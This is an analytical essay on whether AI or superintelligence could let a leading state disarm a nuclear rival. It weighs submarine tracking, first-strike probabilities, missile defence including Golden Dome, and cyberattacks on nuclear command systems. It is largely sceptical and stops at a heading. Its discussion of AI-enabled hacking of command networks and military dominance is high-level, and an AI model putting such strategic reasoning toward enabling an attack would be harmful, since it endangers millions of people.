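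Pimpale proposes looking for the submarines from space. Under certain conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites could pick up. In clear weather, satellites could also use lidar, which fires laser pulses into the water and measures the reflections, to detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Since both methods give only occasional sightings, Pimpale would use underwater drones to follow each submarine once a satellite had found it. The US government is already funding research on such drones.

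A slow submarine leaves less of a wake, and cloud hides submarines from lasers. The attacker must locate every submarine at the same moment, so it can't wait for good weather over each one in turn. Most underwater drones also have low endurance, and they can't communicate far without revealing themselves. Winter-Levy thinks covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

A defender could jam or sabotage an attacker's sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines usually operate close to home, where their navies can protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study in which the researcher Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

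*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first deployment. Stefanick's 20 years would shrink to two. One possible advance is in superconductors, which carry current without resistance and make extremely sensitive detectors of the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. Today's superconducting sensors need extreme cold. AI might help discover materials that work at higher temperatures, which would make it easier to put many detectors at sea, though nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

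The OpenAI paper offers this as an illustration and says that nobody can yet measure how much AI speeds up science. Faster research might not find a way around the physical limits. But a skeptic can't rely on a forecast that assumes research continues at its normal pace, because the argument is that AI would speed it up. It's more reasonable to say that no published method would find every submarine, but that superintelligence might discover one that would.

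Lieber and Press's best evidence is historical. They say that for periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy more cautiously describes a window in which the US Navy was "pretty good" at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Both accounts show that a submarine force can become vulnerable without its owner doing much about it for years.

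However, the evidence of a threat is weaker for American submarines than for Russian and Chinese ones. Saperstein, a physicist who also wrote to the newsletter, objected that Lieber and Press had not established a significant threat to any missile submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), made the narrower objection that the article gave no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of the American submarine force. Lieber and Press say that the problem is greater for Russia and China, because the United States leads in undersea warfare technology and keeps investing in it. Winter-Levy adds that American submarines can reach the open ocean directly from either coast.

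Many arguments for racing appeal to the fear that China will get AGI first and disarm the United States. Of the disarming strikes under discussion, this one has the least evidence behind it. China would have to find American submarines in tens of millions of square miles of water, and it would start with much less experience tracking them than the US Navy has tracking Soviet ones. An American strike on China looks less implausible, so Chinese leaders have more reason to fear an American AGI project than American leaders have to fear a Chinese one.

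### Whether AI would make it affordable

Pimpale argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike have been mostly financial, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The argument doesn't rely on unknown inventions. An AI that did most of the design, testing paperwork and project management would let the leading country build satellite constellations, accurate missiles and interceptors all at once, while the lagging country still paid the old prices for its countermeasures.

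The evidence for this comes from the aerospace industry, which employs many engineers and is in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on manufacturing and launches, including engineers' salaries as well as welding and materials. Pimpale expects larger savings on military hardware, because security clearances and regulatory paperwork make it more expensive.

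If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still have to pay for production, so their costs would fall by a factor of between two and three. For costs to fall tenfold, production would also have to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper, and Pimpale says the forecast doesn't depend on better robots. Some of that saving could come from the engineering included in component prices. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand, largely because manufacturers sell so few of them. But an order for a thousand satellites would spread the engineering cost with or without AI, as SpaceX has shown by building Starlink satellites for about $250,000 each.

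Pimpale also concedes that research can only go as fast as people can run experiments. An AI could design a submarine detector in a day, but a navy would still have to test it at sea against real submarines in different weather.

A tenfold saving therefore looks optimistic without robots, but even a threefold saving would bring MacDonald's radar constellation down from a few hundred billion dollars to perhaps a hundred billion, which a superpower could afford over several years. But MacDonald also found that cheap countermeasures would defeat the satellites, and better AI on the other side wouldn't make netting more expensive. Pimpale's best reply is that the leading country would see through new countermeasures faster than its rival could invent them. This could be true of decoys that look slightly wrong on radar, but it is harder to see how it would work against tunnels.

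Fetter and Sankaran add that the same technologies can protect an arsenal. Large constellations of small satellites can give warning of attack and carry launch orders, and they are much harder to destroy than the few big satellites now used for this. A country can buy some of this technology without leading in AI.

Building on this scale would also be hard to hide, and rivals would start to respond when they noticed thousands of new satellites or vast numbers of ocean drones. Winter-Levy worries more about a leap in the ability to interpret data that a state already collects, because nobody outside would see it. If AI found a reliable trace of submarines in existing sonar recordings, the country that owned the submarines might not know they had become detectable. This is probably the most dangerous version of the counterforce route, but it would work only if the recordings contained such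 a trace.

### The chance that nothing survives

Having to destroy every launcher makes a successful strike less likely than the odds of destroying any one launcher suggest. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same probability p of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
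|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that was right about each of 100 launchers 99 per cent of the time would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the defender built another 100, that chance would fall to 13 per cent.

There are fewer submarines to destroy, but missing one matters more. If a country had four at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all four 81 per cent of the time. Otherwise, at least one would survive with its full load of missiles. The attacker would also have to succeed against submarines, launchers, silos and launch on warning in the same attack. If it had a 90 per cent chance against each, and these chances were independent, it would succeed against all four 66 per cent of the time.

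In a real strike, failures against different targets would not be independent. The attacker would use the same satellites, software and intelligence against many targets, so its mistakes would tend to occur together. This can improve the odds of a perfect strike. If a tracking system finds all 100 launchers 99 per cent of the time and misses them all the other 1 per cent, each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being found. The chance that none survives is then 99 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if failures were independent, but when the strike fails, all 100 launchers survive.

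Shared mistakes also limit how confident an attacker can be. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has a type of decoy or a hidden base that the attacker doesn't know about, no improvement in tracking the known launchers will raise the chance of total success above 95 per cent. More intelligence might reduce that 5 per cent chance, but the attacker has to estimate it without knowing what it has missed. An AI could calculate the risk of failing to destroy the known launchers very precisely and still be wrong about the risk from unknown decoys or bases.

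### Would a leader take the gamble?

Whether a first strike could work depends first on what counts as success. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. One holds that a first strike is pointless unless it destroys practically everything, because even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be "absolutely devastating". Ten per cent of China's arsenal would be about 60 warheads. The other school, which the US government has long supported, wants to limit the damage as far as possible, and sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Lieber and Press lean towards the second school and want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons.

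If a nuclear war is about to happen anyway, the second school has a point, but that doesn't show that the winner of the AGI race takes all. A country that could cut the number of warheads reaching it from 300 to 30 would be better placed in a crisis, and its threats might be more credible, but its rival could still destroy 30 targets if pushed too far. Few governments would accept that risk to dictate another country's laws.

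The leader also has to believe the estimated odds of success. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. A navy can practise following submarines, but nobody can rehearse the whole strike. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI could also help the defender deceive the attacker, so the president would have to trust that the system had seen through deceptions designed by another AI.

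Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers attempting a disarming strike, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and even one successful attack could be intolerable. Pimpale disputes the first two premises, and Weisiger's conclusion won't persuade anyone who expects AI to reverse them. His more general point is harder to dismiss. Even brilliant strategies, such as Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940, were gambles when leaders chose them. An AGI might find the best available strategy and still be unable to make it safe.

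Leaders have also had moral reasons to hold back. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to build a bomb. Winter-Levy says that American leaders didn't want another war, didn't want to be the aggressor, and doubted that the public would accept a preventive strike. Scholars call the wider reluctance to use nuclear weapons the nuclear taboo.

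Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken the nuclear taboo. A Cold War counterforce strike would have killed tens of millions of people, mostly through fallout. Missiles that land within a few metres of a silo could use very small warheads, which might reduce the deaths to tens of thousands. Governments have been willing to start wars with death tolls in that range. But the taboo is partly about using nuclear weapons at all, and a president would still have to order the use of hundreds. Small warheads also leave less room for error. Blast radius grows with the cube root of a warhead's power, so a warhead a thousandth as powerful covers a hundredth of the area. That is enough to destroy a silo whose exact position is known, but to destroy a missile truck that has moved since it was last seen, the attacker needs either much better tracking or the large warheads that kill millions.

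The case for striking first gets stronger if the leader fears an attack. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warn that new technologies might create incentives for preemption. A government that thought its rival was about to strike, or was months away from being able to, wouldn't expect peace if it held back, so even a bad gamble could look better than waiting. Measures that protect an arsenal can add to the danger. Missile crews that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears for its communications might let junior officers decide whether to launch.

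In Pimpale's longer account, the leading country might not need to strike. It could reveal that it had nuclear primacy, and a rival that saw no hope of retaliating might give in. Pimpale adds that publicity would give the rival time to work on countermeasures. The rival could also send its submarines to sea and scatter its launchers, making them harder to destroy than in peacetime. And because it would know which of its launchers were decoys, it might rate its chances of retaliating much higher than the attacker did. Secrecy avoids these problems, but a secret capability can't frighten a rival into giving in, so the attacker would have to strike.

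Pimpale accepts that even a well-executed strike would probably miss something, perhaps a submarine or a few missiles launched before they could be destroyed. The plan depends on missile defences to intercept any surviving missiles.

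## Shooting down the missiles that survive

The United States has worked on defences against long-range missiles for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion on them. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) found that no system so far had proved effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring "impenetrable missile defense". Pimpale's argument requires a less capable defence, because the defence would face only the missiles that a first strike had missed.

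### Three chances to hit a missile

An intercontinental missile's flight has three phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright plume that satellites can see. The warheads are still attached, so one hit can stop them all. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with anything else the missile has released. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere and reach their targets in about a minute. Interceptors have to be based very close to a target to reach the warheads in time, so terminal defences can protect a city or a command post but not a whole country.

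Boost-phase defence would be the most useful, but interceptors are rarely close enough. One based on land, at sea or in the air typically has to be launched within about 500 kilometres of where it hits the missile, and many Russian and Chinese silos are much farther inland than that. The alternative is to put interceptors in orbit, but satellites in low orbit can't hover over a missile field, so at any moment nearly all of them are elsewhere. Engineers measure this with the absentee ratio, the total number of interceptors in orbit divided by the number in position.

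*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) explains how to estimate an interceptor's range. The range is the interceptor's speed multiplied by the time the missile's engines keep burning after the launch is detected and the decision to fire is made. China's northern silos probably hold DF-31 missiles, which may burn for about 190 seconds. If detection and decision take 30 seconds, an interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres a second has 160 seconds to reach the missile, which gives it a range of 640 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 1/270 of the area the satellites have to patrol, which runs from 42 degrees north to 42 degrees south. Keeping one interceptor in range of each of the 110 silos at Hami, China's densest field, would therefore take about 29,000 satellites. Starlink, the largest existing constellation, has about 10,500.

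That allows one shot at each missile, and a second shot would double the number. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the United States would have to replace a fifth of them every year. The American Physical Society's estimates are on a similar scale. The United States would need at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit to stop one of North Korea's solid-fuel missiles, and about 16,000 to stop ten launched together.

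Heavy liquid-fuelled missiles burn for longer and are easier to reach. Stein and colleagues estimate that a constellation to counter Russia's new Sarmat missile might cost only about $4 billion to set up. But most of the warheads would get through, because the interceptors would often arrive after the missile had begun to release them.

Midcourse defence allows more time, but the defender has to work out which object is the warhead. Space has no air to slow a light decoy, so the decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many metal-coated balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them.

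Only one system now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles, and it intercepts them in midcourse. The Pentagon built it to stop a few missiles from North Korea. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which cost about $70 million each. It has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and the testers made the task easier by programming the interceptors in advance with how the target and decoys would differ in brightness. In a real attack, commanders would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so about ten such objects would use up all 44.

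A rival could also blind the system. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the main tracking radars couldn't follow warheads behind it.

The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 edition of the physicists' study (Breaking Defense, 2022), and the Pentagon's testing office says the system can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. That is a much smaller claim than saying it could defend against Russia or China, which the study did not assess because it would be harder still.

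### What more intelligence would fix

AI could help with some of these problems. The Missile Defense Agency has made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that hits the warhead, and cancelled the last in 2019 over technical problems and rising costs. Better engineers might have succeeded. Current kill vehicles also receive very little data from other sensors in flight. An AI that combined 20 minutes of radar and infrared observations of every object might notice that one of the balloons was cooling or wobbling differently from the rest.

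But the rival decides what the sensors will see. It can hide the warhead in one of many balloons, give each balloon a different shape, coating and temperature so that no object looks like a known warhead, and test them indoors, where nobody is watching. An AI trained on earlier missile tests would have no examples of these balloons. If the defence can't find the warhead, it has to shoot at everything, which takes a very large number of interceptors.

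In the boost phase, AI could save time on detection and decisions. In the Hami example, an AI that decided instantly would extend the flight time from 160 to 190 seconds and cut the number of satellites needed by about 29 per cent. The United States would still need more than 20,000 satellites, and an AI would be deciding whether to fire at what might be a peaceful space launch.

The rest of the problem is physical. Faster interceptors can reach farther, but they need more fuel, which makes them much heavier. Stein and colleagues cite a calculation that an interceptor with a speed of 9.9 kilometres a second would weigh nearly 20 tons. In their estimates, the constellations with the fastest interceptors are the smallest but the most expensive. AI might design a better rocket engine, but someone would still have to build the satellites, test them in space and launch them.

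Aschenbrenner's figure of thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile is about right, since the physicists' estimate for a single solid-fuel missile is 1,600. His shield breaks no laws of physics, but it depends on his growth forecast and on the rival continuing to build missiles that the shield can stop.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is already trying to build a much better missile defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system, now called Golden Dome, to defend the country against missile attacks from major powers as well as from states such as North Korea. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term.

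The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has estimated that a system broadly consistent with the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space account for about 60 per cent of that. Without them the cost would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). The Washington Times (2026) quotes the CBO as saying that even the full system wouldn't be an "impenetrable shield". The CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system and that some missiles would hit their targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

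General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates misunderstand the Pentagon's plans. The CBO's estimate is for a different, hypothetical system, which it had to design from the president's order because the Pentagon had refused its requests for briefings.

*Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports some details of the plan that Guetlein gave in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect mostly existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or a strike by a rogue state. By 2035 it would add lasers or other directed-energy weapons, along with new sensors and communications. The first stage is much less ambitious than the president's order and wouldn't stop a full Russian or Chinese attack.

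The interceptors in space are still prototypes. Twelve companies entered a prize contest worth $3.2 billion, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. Late in 2026 the Pentagon dropped several companies, including SpaceX, from parts of the contest after the first round of tests, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Insider, a Russian news site. Guetlein has said that he won't put the interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable. Funding for the rest of the programme is uncertain too. The Senate majority leader thinks Congress is unlikely to pass the bill containing another $18 billion for it, and the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have questioned the programme's cost.

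So the richest country in the world, with the best AI of 2026, doesn't yet have a working design for the system that Pimpale's plan requires. Much better AI could still make a much better defence possible.

### The attack on Israel in April 2024

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel as evidence that missile defence can work. He says Iran fired 300 missiles and that Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted "99%" of them.

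More than half of those weapons were slow drones. A study by the American Physical Society counts about 170 of them, along with 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own, which left about 60. Around ten of those hit their targets and perhaps another ten missed. The study estimates that the defences stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the ballistic missiles they faced. At the same rate, between 6 and 12 of 30 nuclear warheads would have got through.

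Intercontinental missiles would also have been much harder to stop.

| | Iran's ballistic missiles | Intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Iran gave notice of the attack | About half an hour of flight, perhaps with no notice |
| Distance and speed | About 1,000 km at about 3 km a second | 10,000 km or more at over 7 km a second |
| Decoys | Several of the defending systems work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind | Light decoys stay with the warhead through space |
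| Cost of one leak | Slight damage to an air base | Perhaps a million deaths in a large city |

The difference in warning matters least for Pimpale's scenario, because a country that struck first would know retaliation was coming and could have its defences ready. The other differences would remain. The attack on Israel is good evidence that rich countries can shoot down drones and many medium-range missiles, which is useful in a conventional war, but it provides very little evidence about whether a defence could stop practically every warhead.

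### Who pays more

Even a defence that worked might be pointless if the rival could overwhelm it cheaply. Strategists measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend $10 for every $1 the rival spends, and the rival wins by building more missiles. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender spends 10 cents for every dollar, and the rival can't win by building more.

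The illustration assumes that one interceptor is enough to stop one missile. Most interceptors in orbit are out of position, so the United States would have to add about 270 satellites for each new missile at Hami, which would cost $27 million at $100,000 each. If the missile cost $1 million, the defender would spend $27 for every $1 the attacker spent. Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, which helps the defender, but real interceptors also cost far more than $100,000. Stein and colleagues use $1.3 million, which they call an extreme low estimate. At that price, the defender would have to spend about $350 million for each new missile.

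It would be hard to put a kill vehicle into orbit for $100,000. A fuelled one might weigh 95 kilograms, and SpaceX charges customers about $4,200 a kilogram, so the launch alone would cost about $400,000. At SpaceX's own reported cost of about $860 a kilogram, the launch would still cost about $82,000, not including the rocket that drives the kill vehicle towards its target.

Ground-based interceptors avoid the absentee problem, but they have to deal with decoys, and a decoy balloon costs much less than any interceptor. Guetlein told senators in April 2026 that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats can't work over the long term, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. He was arguing for cheaper interceptors, which Pimpale also hopes for.

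The rival can also build missiles that burn for less time. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile that burned for only 100 seconds would need to be just 5 per cent heavier. Against such a missile, the interceptors in the Hami example would have 70 seconds instead of 160, and the constellation would need about five times as many satellites, or more than 150,000. Russia designed its Topol-M missile to burn faster for this reason. Rocket engineers worked out how to build such missiles decades ago, so a country that was behind in AI could still do it.

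Shooting at the satellites might be cheaper still. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that undefended interceptors in orbit would cost 40 times as much as the small ground-launched rockets needed to destroy them. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than the rockets in that study. But an attacker would only need to open a gap over the missile fields for a few minutes, not destroy the whole constellation.

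Pimpale's conclusion also depends on costs falling for only one side. If AI makes missiles and interceptors cheaper by the same proportion, the ratio between their costs doesn't change. A rival that was somewhat behind could use its own AI to design better decoys or make missiles more cheaply. The ratio shifts in the leader's favor only if the leader finishes the whole system before the rival's costs fall too. Pimpale expects a lead that large, and thinks a lagging country could end up paying more for each new silo than the leader pays to counter it.

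### Going around the shield

A country that can't get its ballistic missiles through a defence can use other weapons, and Russia has announced several for this purpose. Its Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and its Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range. President Putin has suggested that Sarmat could fly over the South Pole to avoid American defences that face north. In 2021 China reportedly tested a weapon that entered orbit and then released a gliding vehicle. The physicists also mention short-range missiles fired from ships near the American coast.

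Interceptors over a missile field can't stop an underwater vehicle, and cruise missiles fly too low for interceptors that work in space, so the defender would need separate systems against each of these weapons. The CBO's hypothetical system includes 35 new regional sites against cruise missiles and hypersonic missiles, which glide and manoeuvre in flight. An underwater vehicle would take much longer than a missile to cross an ocean, which would make it a poor weapon for a surprise attack. But retaliation can be slow, as long as the government is confident that some of its warheads will arrive.

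A cruise missile on a known airfield is as vulnerable to a first strike as a bomber, and a submarine detector good enough to find missile submarines might also find Poseidon. Still, each new type of weapon gives the attacker something else to find before the strike and stop afterwards.

### How much a leaky defence is worth

Suppose a first strike destroys 95 per cent of a 600-warhead arsenal, which is about the size of China's, and the rival fires the remaining 30. If the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, three will get through on average. The chance of stopping all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent.

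| Warheads fired | Chance of stopping each one | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 30 | 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 600 | 90% | 60 | Practically zero |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 600 | 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |

The defence makes the first strike much easier, because the attacker can limit the damage to three warheads by destroying 95 per cent of the arsenal instead of 99.5 per cent. But three nuclear explosions in large cities could kill millions of people, and a leader who wanted to avoid any would need far better odds. For a 90 per cent chance that no warhead gets through, only one could survive the strike with a 90 per cent defence, or ten with a 99 per cent defence. A single missed submarine might carry many more than ten.

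The last three rows show why missile defence can't replace the first strike. Against a whole arsenal, even a defence that stops 99% of warheads would let about six through, and no country has come close to demonstrating that success rate against warheads accompanied by decoys.

The table also assumes that each warhead's chance of getting through is independent of the others'. But interceptors would tend to fail together, as weapons would in the first strike, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others. Two layers that each stop 70 per cent of warheads will together stop 91 per cent if they fail independently, but only 70 per cent if the same decoys fool both.

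Missile defence works best against a small, disorganised retaliation. A rival that has just lost most of its arsenal may not be able to fire its remaining missiles together, or spare any to attack the defender's radars. Chinese planners have reason to worry about this even without superintelligence. The United States planned to have 60 ships capable of missile defence by 2023, and they could carry hundreds of interceptors of a type that has hit one intercontinental-range target in a test under favourable conditions. The American Physical Society points out that these would make the American stock of interceptors much larger than the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive a first strike.

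The physicists think this gives China a reason to build more missiles, and China has been building them, though it may have other reasons too. A defence protects a country decisively only when it is nearly perfect, and by the time it is, a first strike might face a larger arsenal than its planners expected.

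## Paralysing nuclear command systems by cyberattack

An attacker that could shut down a rival's nuclear command system, and keep it shut down, would need neither a perfect first strike nor a perfect missile defence. Building more missiles wouldn't protect the rival, because its leaders couldn't order anyone to fire them. Aschenbrenner claims in *Situational Awareness* that superhuman hacking could shut down whole militaries. An essay from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, West Point, calls such a capability a "wonder weapon" and accepts that superintelligence might produce one.

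Even sceptics take this possibility seriously. Weisiger thinks cyberattack is the field in which AGI would most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin. But he also thinks AGI could fight a cyberwar far better than anyone does now and still not leave the enemy defenceless.

### Sensors, leaders, links and crews

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) divides a nuclear command system into four parts. Sensors in orbit and on the ground detect an attack. Leaders in command centres decide what to do and order a launch. Communications carry warnings to the leaders and orders to the forces. The fourth part is the forces themselves, whose crews have to receive an order and act on it.

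States build a lot of duplication into their nuclear command systems. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani says the American system has more than 150 components, including infrared satellites that detect the flare of a launch, several kinds of radar, and fixed and mobile command centres. The Modern War Institute puts the number at more than 250, so specialists don't agree on what counts as part of the system. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Other command posts are in aircraft, which the curve of the Earth hides from distant radars.

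Lindsay (2020), in *Digital Strangelove*, writes that commanders want nuclear weapons to be always available for authorised use and never usable without authorisation. Designers of command systems have to reconcile these conflicting goals. Reserving the decision for one leader guards against a rogue launch, but an attacker then has only one person to cut off. Letting more people decide makes paralysis harder but accidents more likely. Countries balance these risks differently, so an attack that worked against one might fail against another.

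### Delaying, confusing and disabling

Claims about hacking a command system can refer to three quite different effects.

| Effect | What happens to the victim | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Warnings or orders arrive late | Destroy the weapons before the system recovers |
| Confusion | Leaders or crews don't know which information to trust | Hope that they hesitate instead of firing |
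| Disabling | No valid order reaches any weapon, and no crew can act without one | Keep it that way until the weapons are gone |

Delaying retaliation would help an attacker most against silo missiles that rely on launch on warning, and would do little against a submarine at sea, which could fire a day later. Winter-Levy therefore sees cyberattack mainly as a way to give an attacker more time to hunt submarines and mobile launchers.

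Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that attackers are more likely to succeed by corrupting data than by shutting down a command centre, and that a few false readings could make operators distrust everything on their screens. But this confusion would be harder to exploit than a shutdown, because nobody can predict whether frightened operators who no longer trust their instruments would wait for better information or fire.

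Without a successful first strike, a cyberattack would stop retaliation only if it disabled nuclear command systems and kept them disabled. Pimpale doesn't expect this. He considers it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright, but expects AI to help an attacker confuse or delay them.

The United States prepared for something similar during the Cold War under a programme called CANOPY WING, which Gartzke and Lindsay describe. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents on the programme, which reportedly included ways to block Soviet communications just before an attack, destroy command centres, and issue false orders to Soviet forces in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone seriously planned to use these methods without also attacking the Soviet arsenal, because the Soviet Union would soon have recovered and, expecting a strike,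 hurried to ready its weapons. According to Lindsay, the Soviets learned of the programme from a spy in NATO and changed their communications procedures.

### Old machines and many channels

Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons aren't networked, so hackers would more likely target the systems that transmit launch orders. But those systems are often old or isolated too. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its missile command network until 2019. Weisiger says that an AGI would have no reliable way past an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. Lindsay (2019) wrote in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated".

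Isolating a system from the internet protects it well but not completely. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, got into a plant that had no internet connection. Gartzke and Lindsay say it took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. Stuxnet slowed Iran's enrichment programme but did not end it.

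There is some evidence that command systems are weaker than their owners would like. In 1979 an American task group called the country's warning and communications systems "fragile", and a report two years later found that the United States couldn't be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack and stay connected to their forces. The system has improved since then, but the public summary of a 2015 audit still mentioned gaps. Operators have also caused false warnings by accident, in one case by loading a training tape into a live system. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that if something can happen by mistake, someone might be able to cause it on purpose, though the staff in the training tape incident noticed the mistake and recovered.

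Arguments that rely on floppy disks will also get weaker as governments replace old equipment. Digital upgrades can make a command system more reliable, but Lindsay warns that complicated software fails in ways that are hard to model. According to Schneider, modern warning networks draw on so many sensors that losing one hardly matters. But the data goes to a few large processing centres, which are more attractive targets than any single satellite.

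An attacker that did get in would still have to block every channel for launch orders at once. If a country has five independent channels and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one, its chance of blocking all five is 59 per cent. With ten channels, that chance falls to 35 per cent.

Channels that share software or components aren't independent, because a single flaw might compromise all of them. Lindsay therefore recommends using varied software. Schneider thinks the most dangerous cyberattack would exploit a hidden weakness in components that many weapons share, since a state with such access might be confident enough to strike first. It would also be the most difficult, because the attacker would have to tamper with the supply chain years in advance. Superintelligence might design a better flaw, but the attacker would still have to wait for the rival to install the parts.

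### Retaliation without an order

Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation, because some governments have arranged for it to go ahead without them. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. A commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. The letter is on paper in a safe, so it cannot be hacked. An attacker could try to keep the crew from learning of the strike, but losing contact with Britain would help make the commander suspect that the country had been destroyed.

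Governments can also delegate launch authority in advance. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and he had them all briefed because he worried about how they might interpret this. Today, as far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could give more people that authority if it feared that AI-enabled drones might assassinate the president.

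Winter-Levy says the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, officially called Perimeter, was designed to trigger retaliation by itself if it judged that the leadership had been destroyed, while the Modern War Institute calls it semi-automated and says it would have passed launch authority down to lower levels. Russia has reportedly kept it in service. In 2022 North Korea announced that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". China publishes little about its nuclear command arrangements, so outsiders can't be sure whether a Chinese submarine crew could fire without hearing from Beijing.

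A state that feared AI could go further. Goldstein and Salib describe a system that would launch unless it regularly received a coded signal not to. An attacker that cut communications would cause the launch it was trying to prevent. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous, since a broken transmitter could start a war, but a government that expected to lose its independence might accept the danger.

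All of these arrangements protect a country only if some of its weapons survive physical attack. But they mean that an attacker can't rely on hacking to neutralise the weapons it failed to find.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

A military can test a new missile at a range, but it can't test malware on another country's nuclear command system, because the victim might take the test for the beginning of a first strike. Winter-Levy says that the attacker would have to practise on a model of the target, which would only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret network. He adds that the attacker would probably need to keep its access open for a long time, giving the defender more chances to notice. A routine update could also close off the access without the attacker realising.

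A superintelligence could probably build a very accurate copy of any system whose design it knew, and it might steal the design documents. But it couldn't reproduce a back-up radio that those documents didn't mention, or predict which procedures an officer would ignore in an emergency.

The attacker wouldn't know whether the attack had worked either. If the victim had not fired after an hour, its orders might have failed to get through, but its leaders might also be waiting for confirmation, or its submarine commanders might not yet have opened their letters. These would look much the same from outside. The president or general secretary who ordered the attack would have to commit to it without any evidence that it would work, and might still be unsure the next day.

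### What the 2026 evidence on AI hacking covers

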